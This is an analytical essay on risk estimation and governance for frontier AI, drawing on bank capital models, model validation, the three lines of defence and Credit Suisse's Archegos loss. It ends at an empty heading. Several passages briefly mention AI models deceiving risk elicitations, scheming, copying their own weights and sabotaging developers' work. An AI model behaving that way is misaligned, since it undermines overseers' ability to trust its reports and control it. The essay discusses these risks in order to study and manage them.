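Banks faced a similar problem with operational losses, which come from things like fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Most are small, but a few are enormous. Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to set the capital it held against these losses. It had to hold enough to cover the losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted this approach.

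The Committee did not prescribe a method. A bank typically estimated how many losses it had each year and how their sizes varied, then simulated many thousands of years and found the total annual loss that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeded. However many years it simulated, the bank relied mostly on the same few years of real losses.

Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above €1 million, and the chance that any one of them exceeds *x* million euros is 1/*x*^*a*. The loss that the bank should suffer only once in 1,000 years is then 10,000^(1/*a*) million euros. From five years of data, or 50 losses, the bank might estimate *a* at 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2. That is too little data to show whether *a* is 1.3, 1.5 or 1.7, but the once-in-1,000-years loss would be €1.2 billion at 1.3, €464 million at 1.5 and €225 million at 1.7.

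The Committee acknowledged in its own rules that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable for a business with few observed losses and a small chance of very large ones, so banks might have to rely more on experts' scenarios there. Banks also had to use outside data, such as losses pooled across the industry, especially where they might suffer infrequent but severe losses.

In March 2016 the Committee proposed to remove the approach. It explained in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) that the approach was inherently complex and that banks modelled their losses too differently to compare, which had made their risk calculations more variable and "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. The replacement was a standard formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. Better Regulation's *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2020) gives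 31 December 2022 as the date the old chapter lapsed.

If the data are compatible with a one-in-1,000-year loss of either €225 million or €1.2 billion, the choice of method largely determines the estimate, and two banks with similar risks can report very different figures. Banks also had a reason to prefer methods that gave low figures, because a lower figure reduced the capital they needed. The Committee did not say that such losses were impossible to estimate.

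*Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024), from the industry association ORX, reports that many banks saw a chance to adapt their operational risk models for day-to-day risk management. A risk model can still help a firm decide which losses to work on first even if it is too unreliable to set the firm's capital. An AI developer might use a risk model to choose between safeguards without relying on it to prove that the remaining risk is small enough.

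### When the argument itself may be wrong

Better data would not remove every problem with very small probabilities. Suppose a developer's analysts conclude that an AI model has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance has two parts:

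P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 100 when it is, the total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the analysts' figure of 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. If they refined their argument until it gave 1 in a billion, the total would hardly change.

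The same correction barely changes an ordinary bank model's estimate. If a credit score gives an applicant a 4% chance of default, and there is a 1% chance that the score is flawed and the true figure is 10%, the corrected estimate is 4.06%.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw does not seem too high an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also calculate from hospital studies that staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the times they give a drug, even though lives depend on getting it right. This evidence is not about AI risk analysis, but a new field with few established methods is unlikely to make fewer mistakes.

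"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in an argument's theory, model and calculation. An AI developer's theory might wrongly assume that an AI model that fails a task in testing can't do it in use. The developer's risk model might leave out the theft of model weights. The calculation might contain a slip like the one in JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss the first two errors.

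Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flaw in the argument behind it is more likely to mean the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that for ordinary estimates the true risk might just as well be lower. Every argument might be flawed, but they don't conclude that no estimate can be good enough, because a second, independent argument helps. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 2 in a million. Two safety arguments that rely on the same capability tests would not get this benefit.

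The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be about 2 in a million even with only one argument, so the calculation doesn't show that the true risk is 1 in 10,000. But anyone who claims a risk of 1 in a million also has to defend two numbers that risk reports seldom give: the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is.

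*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of safety estimates for leading-edge science experiments. Its most extreme example is a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, although nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

### Scenarios and reverse stress tests

Scenario analysis is useful even when nobody can estimate an event's probability. People who know the business describe a plausible severe event and work out its effects. The Basel Committee required banks to do this for high-severity losses under the Advanced Measurement Approach, and wanted them to consider several losses occurring at once.

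AIG's staff could have worked through a scenario in which the mortgage securities the company had insured lost a fifth of their market value, without knowing how likely that was. They would have had to look up how much cash the contracts would require AIG to post. A developer could similarly describe the theft of an AI model's weights, including how long staff would take to notice and what the thief could do by then. It might discover that it keeps no record of who has copied the weights.

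Scenario analysis is a weak way to estimate likelihood. A detailed story tends to seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only lower its probability. The Committee expected banks to correct these errors over time by comparing their experts' assessments with actual losses, but for a catastrophe there would be no losses to compare.

An ordinary stress test might show how a bank would do if unemployment reached 10%, but managers can be tempted to choose a recession that the bank would survive. In a reverse stress test, they have to assume that the bank has failed, perhaps because depositors have fled and no one will lend to it, and explain what events could have led to that.

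A developer could start by imagining an epidemic that someone caused with help from its AI model. The attacker might have got past the filters, used a stolen copy of the weights, or bought access to a customer's fine-tuned variant. Staff would then list what had to go wrong on each route. If all three routes depend on the same mistaken capability test, staff should recheck that test before the filters.

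*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptation of reverse stress testing for AI in which assessors trace paths forward from what a system can do to the harm it might cause, and also backward from the harm. Using both directions probably catches more paths than using either alone. But assessors still have to imagine the paths, and a reverse stress test by itself doesn't give the probability of any of them.

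### Fault trees

Nuclear engineers wanted to estimate the probability of accidents but had very few to count. Jackson and colleagues trace the engineers' method to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as damage to a reactor's core, and breaks it down into its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. An event tree runs forward from the first fault and branches according to whether each safety system works.

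This approach is attractive because engineers can test the parts even if they never see the whole reactor fail. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help only if a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a system that monitors accounts all miss the attack. If testers try 300 attacks on each safeguard and none gets through, the 3/*n* bound for each is 1 in 100. If the three safeguards failed independently, all would fail together about 1 time in a million. The developer would reach that figure with 900 tests instead of 3 million tests of the whole system.

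The three safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, since someone who can disguise a request well enough to get past the first filter will often get past the others. If the first filter misses 1 attack in 100 and each of the others then misses half of what reaches it, all three fail 1 time in 400. That is 2,500 times the 1-in-1,000,000 estimate that assumes independence, although each safeguard might still pass its own tests. A thief with a copy of the model's weights could avoid all three safeguards, so a complete fault tree would need an OR gate that includes theft as another route.

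Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, yet most current models of AI risk assume the inputs are independent. They think this assumption is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. Fault trees also require people to list the ways a system can fail. Engineers know most of the ways a pump can break, but no comparable list exists for an AI model that can attempt almost any task.

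### Asking experts for numbers

When nobody can measure an input, analysts often ask experts to estimate it. Expert elicitation does this under set rules for what the experts see, when they may confer and how to combine their answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to estimate how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks.

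Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. For each input, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. A single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, needed up to 50 estimates from each expert.

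The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for attacks without AI and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of it.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. Some experts may have been far too sure of themselves, but the group average could also be wrong. Elicitation can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, but not that they are right. Experts on catastrophes have had no chance to learn from past predictions about them.

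### A quantified risk model for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues used the experts' estimates in one of the nine risk models they built, each for a different kind of attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the steps. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into stages, estimate the risk without AI, and then estimate how the numbers would change if an AI model could complete certain benchmark tasks.

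The yearly harm is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. With invented numbers, 100 groups making 10 attempts each, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of harm a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $51 million. Errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the total could be off by a factor of 16.

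Murray and colleagues therefore report a distribution instead of a single result. They have a computer repeatedly draw values from the experts' ranges and calculate the harm each time. For quantities, they use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the most likely number of attackers is 100 but the range runs from 50 to 600, the mean is 175. A small chance of a very high value can therefore affect the result as much as the best guess does.

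In seven of the nine risk models, AI with October 2025 capabilities increased the estimated harm. The increase was significantly larger for an AI system that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks used. The best results at the time were 55% of tasks on one benchmark and 12.5% on the other. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now. No single factor explained the increase across all the risk models.

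Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and had one human expert look for implausible values. On ransomware, where the two could be compared, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If its quantity estimates were also too low for the other scenarios, those eight risk models understate the risk.

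Jackson and colleagues also point out that this method relies on an AI model to estimate the dangers of AI models. A model that could recognise the purpose of the questions might give misleading answers. This problem seems minor for a study of ransomware in 2025, but it would be serious if a developer used its newest model to help justify releasing that model.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider comparisons more useful, such as their finding that AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Publishing the numbers also lets a critic identify the estimate that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a phrase like "moderate risk".

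### Checking a risk model without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws partly on a workshop where 22 experts identified validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. An insurer can check its flood model against flood records. Nobody has such records for catastrophic AI risk, and waiting for a catastrophe to provide them would defeat the purpose of the model.

The participants suggested some partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which guesses affect the result most. They can also test one part of the risk model, for example by comparing the experts' estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with the result of an uplift trial. Several teams can also build separate risk models and compare them. Two teams might disagree widely about yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and a developer could act on that agreement.

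Adding detail to a risk model doesn't always improve it. Each added step needs another estimate, and if the estimates are poor, the result may only look more precise. The workshop also concluded that many current methods may give only lower bounds, because analysts can model just a few of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but it can't show that a risk is acceptable, since the true risk may be higher.

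### Numerical limits on risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start from an explicit limit on risk, as in aviation. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Showing by direct testing that an aircraft meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so aircraft makers have to rely heavily on analysis of tested parts.

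Their illustrative limit for AI is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is loose, because at 10% a year the chance of at least one such event within ten years is 65%.

Engineers can use a yearly probability only after someone translates it into things they can measure. Campos and colleagues pair a key risk indicator, such as an AI model's score on a dangerous task, with a key control indicator, such as how often a filter stops attacks. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet a corresponding threshold.

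Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a successful attack. Suppose also that analysts expect 100 serious attempts a year, and that 1 in 100 would succeed using the AI model without a filter. That would be one success a year on average, so the filter has to stop 99.9% of attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 3,000 test attacks, all blocked, to support that figure. If a more capable model raised the success rate to 1 in 10, the filter would have to stop 99.99%, and the developer would need about 30,000. Engineers can use these targets, but the targets depend on the estimate of 100 serious attempts, which is still a guess.

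There is a good case for stating the limit anyway. A developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and without a number, outsiders can't tell what it is or whether it is rising. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the level through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but does not set an acceptable probability.

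The main argument against a limit is that a developer could produce an estimate that meets it even if the real risk is higher. Banks' experience with the Advanced Measurement Approach suggests that each developer might use its own method and have a commercial reason to prefer a low estimate. Regulators would have no outcomes to check the estimates against. If the limit were 1 in a million, the chance that a developer's argument was wrong would probably exceed the limit.

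These problems affect low estimates more than high ones. If a risk model leaves out many routes to disaster and still gives a yearly chance of 5%, against a limit of 1%, the developer has a strong reason to stop. If it gives 0.1%, the missing routes could easily bring the true risk above the limit. A sensible rule would treat a high estimate as enough to block a release, but would require evidence beyond a low estimate to approve one.

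Some of that evidence need not involve probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They doubt that anyone can yet give strong guarantees about an AI model's behaviour. But a developer can sometimes guarantee things about the model's surroundings. For example, if someone has checked that an agent's machine has no connection to the servers that hold the agent's weights, nobody has to estimate how often the agent would try to copy them over such a connection.

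## Giving reviewers independence and power

A risk estimate reduces risk only if someone acts on it. JPMorgan's reviewers found faults in the VaR spreadsheets and set conditions, but nobody made the investment office meet them. Banks try to prevent this by deciding in advance who reviews whose work, whom the reviewers report to, and what they can stop.

### Competence, incentive and influence

The Federal Reserve and OCC made "effective challenge" of models the guiding principle of SR 11-7. A reviewer who lacks the competence, incentive or influence to challenge a model is of little use.

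Competence means technical knowledge and familiarity with the business. Suppose a developer's lawyers review a test of whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen. They may be honest and able to block the launch, but they can't tell that the testers gave the model a broken search tool, so they approve the launch.

An expert with the power to stop a launch may still not want to. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of the company's shares and expects a three-month delay to cut the share price by 5%. Recommending the delay would cost the reviewer $100,000. The agencies wanted banks to separate reviewers from developers and to tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. At a company that pays its staff largely in shares, moving reviewers to another department leaves this incentive in place.

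If reviewers lack influence, nobody acts on their findings, even when they are accurate. In the agencies' view, influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. They wanted a bank's control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. If the staff let the business use a model before validation was complete, the agencies wanted them to set a deadline for finishing it.

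Strengthening only one of the three may not help much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers notice 80% of serious flaws and report half of those, and managers fix 30% of those reported. The company then fixes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%, of its serious flaws. If reviewers noticed every flaw, that would rise to 15%. If managers instead fixed 90% of what reviewers reported, it would rise to 36%. A developer that already employs excellent evaluators may therefore gain more from giving them authority than from hiring more of them.

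Outsiders can check reviewers' influence to some extent. The agencies suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use, because of validation. An AI developer could similarly publish how many releases its reviewers had delayed or changed. A year with none would be ambiguous, because the engineers might have fixed the faults before the review, but that explanation would be less plausible after several such years.

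In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept the principle and named expertise, independence and organisational standing as its conditions. They added that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. That is sensible, since reviewers in a separate department can still be timid. But a rigorous reviewer is in a weak position if their manager also runs the launch, and the new guidance makes that arrangement easier for a bank to defend.

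### Who sits in each line

Organisations usually give reviewers independence and power through the three lines of defence. Schuett starts from the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 update of the model and works out who would do each job at an AI company.

| Line | At a bank | At an AI company | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: owns the risk | Lending teams and traders | Research and product teams, under the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer | Chief executive |
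| Second: supports and challenges | Credit risk staff, model validators, compliance | Risk management team under a chief risk officer, legal and compliance team | Chief executive, and the board's risk committee |
| Third: checks both | Internal audit | Internal audit team under a chief audit executive, perhaps with an ethics board | The board's audit committee |

Reporting lines matter more than job titles. Most audit committee members work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them. Internal auditors who report directly to the committee give it information that the executives have not selected. A chief risk officer who reports to the risk committee can take a warning there if the chief executive ignores it.

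An AI company's safety researchers are harder to place in the first or second line than a bank's validators. In Schuett's sample organisation chart, the head of alignment works under the chief scientific officer, in the first line. This makes sense if the team trains the model to behave well or builds its filters, because judging whether those measures were good enough would mean reviewing its own work. Schuett adds that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies arguably should not give them the second line's job.

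The same department can belong in different lines at different companies. Lawyers are in the first line if they decide whether a product complies with the law, because they then own part of the risk, and in the second if they only advise the people who decide. Schuett also advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, because it makes each of them less responsible.

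Large technology companies already have internal auditors, who would need to learn about AI. Smaller research laboratories would usually have to set up internal auditing. Neither kind of company appeared to have adopted the full three-line model when Schuett wrote.

### What the evidence covers

The three lines model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett notes that this figure excludes respondents who had not heard of the model, so the true share was probably lower. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had adopted it, with 96% adoption among financial institutions.

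Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to have a good risk function, and companies implement the model so differently that comparing them is difficult. There is some evidence on internal audit alone. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones, and managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. But the sample is small, and managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen.

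Three studies of banks test parts of the idea more directly. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for instance, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail losses as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days.

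Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had smaller tail losses and fewer bad loans during it. Higher scores also went with smaller tail losses across the whole period from 1995 to 2010. Pay and rank are close to what the agencies meant by influence, so this is probably the best evidence that influence matters. But a cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the board's caution could explain the results. The tail-loss measure also covers only shareholders' losses on about a dozen bad days a year, and such days are far more common than catastrophes.

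The other two studies concern incentives. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared the VaR figures of 18 large banks with their actual trading results between 2002 and 2012. If a bank's 1% VaR is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure on about 0.6 days in a quarter of 63 trading days. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the figure on about 1.3 more days in the following quarter. Banks short of capital had the most to gain from a low VaR figure, because it reduced the capital they had to hold. The figures were therefore least reliable when banks were short of capital, which is when other people most needed them.

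Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks after 2007, when supervisors began to let them set capital for business loans from their own default estimates. The banks moved their portfolios to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules at the same time. The 2016 version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* found that the banks' estimates for loans under the new rules were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Yet the banks charged higher interest on those same loans. This suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk, so lack of skill would not easily explain the low estimates.

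AI developers have a similar reason to welcome low scores on dangerous-capability tests. The German study suggests checking those scores by comparing the official estimate with what the company's own staff do. Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent is very unlikely to misuse passwords, but its security team refuses to give the agent access to any. The team may just be careful, but a reviewer should ask what the team knows about the agent.

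### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had all three lines in place when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client in March 2021. Its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and Credit Suisse published the firm's findings in its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on a few companies' shares through equity swaps, in which a bank pays the client if a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank normally buys the share to cover its side, so it loses money if the price collapses and the client can't pay. To protect itself, the bank collects margin, money the client deposits in advance.

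In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%, from an average of about 20%, after Archegos said a competitor charged less. The bank kept the right to demand more margin at three days' notice. Its staff cited this right as a reason not to worry, but they called it a "nuclear" option and never used it.

A unit inside the business managed the risk day to day. The credit risk department, which was independent of the business, set two limits. One applied to potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank was likely to lose if Archegos defaulted. The other applied to the loss in a stress scenario. Archegos exceeded both limits for months.

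| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Stress scenario | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Almost $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Milder stress scenario | Almost $500 million | $250 million |

The business asked for a milder scenario, and the bank's risk department agreed to replace "Severe Equity Crash" with "Bad Week". Archegos was over the limit even under the milder scenario. In early 2021 the department downgraded Archegos's credit rating and at about the same time raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million. A developer could similarly replace a hard capability test with an easier one and then raise the threshold.

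Around September 2020, the department's analyst for Archegos told a supervisor that the unit inside the business was short of staff, had lost its experienced people, and was being run by a salesperson. The unit's new head had in fact covered Archegos in a sales and marketing role for several years. The supervisor agreed that the unit was not managing the risk properly. When the two of them raised this with the unit, its staff said that things were improving.

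A committee of senior executives discussed Archegos later that month. The bank had set up the committee to examine this kind of client after losing $214 million on another fund earlier in the year. The committee asked the risk department to report any changes and return to the matter at a future meeting, but set no deadline. It did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. By then Archegos had positions of about $20 billion with the business that arranged its swaps, whose next-largest client had $5 billion.

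The bank's rules for another part of Archegos's account would have required $3 billion more in margin. The head of the risk unit inside the business knew this figure but apparently did not give it to the risk department, and asked for a more lenient calculation, which came to $1.3 billion. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos did not soon accept new terms. None of its members could later remember where that number came from, and the bank never collected the money. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank returned $2.4 billion to Archegos, with the risk department's approval, because the shares had risen.

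The shares fell the following week, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos two days before the default. Archegos had brought the business $16 million in revenue in 2020, so the loss equalled more than 300 years of revenue at that rate.

Paul, Weiss thought that the bank had controls and that its systems had detected the danger. Staff had identified the risk, but nobody forced a decision. The business feared losing the client. Some risk staff discounted the breaches because they distrusted the exposure figures after a change in method. Senior risk managers did not back their junior colleagues. The committee was supposed to refer a case upwards only if its members disagreed, and they did not. Everyone involved could assume that someone else was dealing with the risk.

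Credit Suisse paid for the investigation, so the findings should be treated with some caution. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary in Risk.net, notes that the findings largely supported the bank's initial response. But British and American regulators also sharply criticized how the business was run, so the main account is probably sound.

At Credit Suisse, a breach had no effect until somebody chose to act. A developer could instead make a breach stop the work automatically. For example, if an AI model crossed a capability threshold and its safeguards were not ready within 14 days, staff would have to switch it off unless the board gave written permission to continue. If a committee was too timid to act, the work would then be delayed rather than continue towards a disaster. Credit Suisse itself later imposed strict time limits for fixing breaches.

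### Criticisms and replies

Regulators and researchers had described most of these failings long before Archegos. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and people in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

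The Commission wanted named senior managers to answer personally for particular parts of a bank, and non-executive directors to protect the heads of the control functions from dismissal. The regime of personal responsibility that Britain adopted in 2016 addresses the problem of blurred duties well, but banks can weaken it in practice. According to the Risk.net commentary, British regulators found that Credit Suisse's London executives had discharged their duties under the regime by signing a service agreement with their American colleagues. The business's two co-heads, one in London and one in New York, each said they were not responsible for running the unit that traded swaps with American clients.

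Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) make the same point about shared responsibility in *Three Lines of Defence*: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is" (quoted in Schuett). They also report a common complaint that internal auditors arrive too late. Still, they think no rival system is as carefully worked out, and that banks have been improving this one. Schuett also thinks the criticisms are serious but do not discredit the model as a whole. That seems fair, but the model could be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough for catastrophic risks.

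*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) identified four weaknesses in banks' risk management. Banks rewarded risk-takers for profit more than for caution. Risk staff were too close to the business to be independent, and often lacked the expertise to challenge it. Internal audit depended on the skill of individual auditors, who might not have enough. A bank can address these weaknesses with better pay rules, separate reporting lines or better recruitment, and Ellul and Yerramilli's study suggests that such differences between banks matter.

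Arndorfer and Minto also proposed a fourth line, consisting of supervisors and outside auditors who would work closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya reply that more lines would make the system too complicated, and that neither banks nor regulators want a new structure. That may be right for ordinary bank losses, but it is less persuasive for catastrophic AI risk, because the first three lines, however many people they include, are staffed entirely by the company that would gain from the release.

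Another criticism, which Schuett credits to Zhivitskaya's earlier research, is that reviewers may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. The missing $3 billion figure at Credit Suisse is a good example. The best remedy is to let reviewers collect evidence themselves. At an AI developer, they would run their own tests and read the logs directly, since a launch team's summary may leave out things the team doesn't want to discuss.

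### Who can stop a release

Frontier developers have parts of the three lines, but executives usually make the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, so the details may have changed.

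Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision before going ahead. In October 2024, the company had appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as responsible scaling officer. Kaplan has ample competence and influence for a reviewer. But a chief science officer leads research, which belongs to the first line in Schuett's scheme, so the same person owned part of the risk and judged whether it was acceptable.

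Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils of Google employees were responsible for approving the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold.

A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its for-profit company. Anthropic and OpenAI designed these structures partly so that directors could put safety ahead of profit. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, answers to its shareholders, and its two founders hold a majority of the votes.

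Formal power over a chief executive may not last, though. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. A law firm's review later found that the dispute had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode doesn't show whether directors could have held firm over a dangerous release. Even then, they would have faced the same staff, many of whom owned shares.

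Exit terms also affect what reviewers will say. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it and ruled out agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. None of the three frameworks seems to specify who sets a safety reviewer's pay or who must approve their dismissal.

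*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. A developer that adopted the best practices of all the others would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another, but a high score for a framework would not prove that reviewers could stop a launch.

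### Internal audit and the EU Code of Practice

The clearest outside pressure on these arrangements comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. Under Commitment 8, a signatory has to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. (The Code uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, including most of the catastrophes that worry frontier developers.)

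These duties closely resemble the three lines with a board above them. Under the Code, one way to meet this part of the commitment is to give the job of monitoring risk management to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. If Anthropic gave that job to a chief science officer, it would have to justify its arrangement in some other way, but it may have given the job to someone else.

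Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss how a developer could provide the assurance. They found little evidence that anyone at the time checked a developer's governance as a whole, or its compliance with its own safety framework. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research tested particular models and safeguards, and security certificates covered other parts of the company.

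An internal auditor could examine the AI model, the systems around it or the company's governance. The auditor might check whether a capability test of the model was valid, whether a request to copy the weights triggers an alarm, or whether the right people approved the last release. Governance audits cost the least and delay releases least, so a reluctant company would probably start with them. Gomez and colleagues warn that governance audits can miss what is happening in practice. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures on paper, but attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had left unpatched.

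It is hard to find reviewers who are both independent and knowledgeable. The people who best understand a developer's safeguards are often those who built them, and they should not audit their own work. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before these people audit the area they worked on. Auditors from an outside firm look more independent, but they know less about the company and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews.

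Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models came out about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between annual audits. Auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from their work. A workable compromise is to audit governance yearly, monitor access logs automatically, and complete a quick review within six to eight weeks of an incident. Even six weeks is a long time to leave the model in use, so the company would need to restrict it until the auditors had finished.

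Giving auditors access to an AI model is riskier than giving them access to a bank's loan files, because leaked model weights could do far more harm than leaked customer details. But auditors who see only a company's policies can judge only what it intends to do. Gomez and colleagues describe intermediate options, such as secure rooms and short, monitored sessions. For example, Apollo Research received limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models when it tested them for scheming. Where even that kind of access is too risky, Gomez and colleagues think auditors should say openly that they can give only limited assurance.

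Anthropic has tried something close to this with a pilot report on the risk of its AI models sabotaging its work. One of its own teams reviewed the report, and so did METR, which relied mostly on written answers, interviews and a checklist. METR could rate how strong the evidence was for each assumption without seeing all of the most sensitive material. Publishing the reviews gave the reviewers some influence, because Anthropic could not quietly ignore their findings. But METR depended on Anthropic to answer truthfully.

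### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

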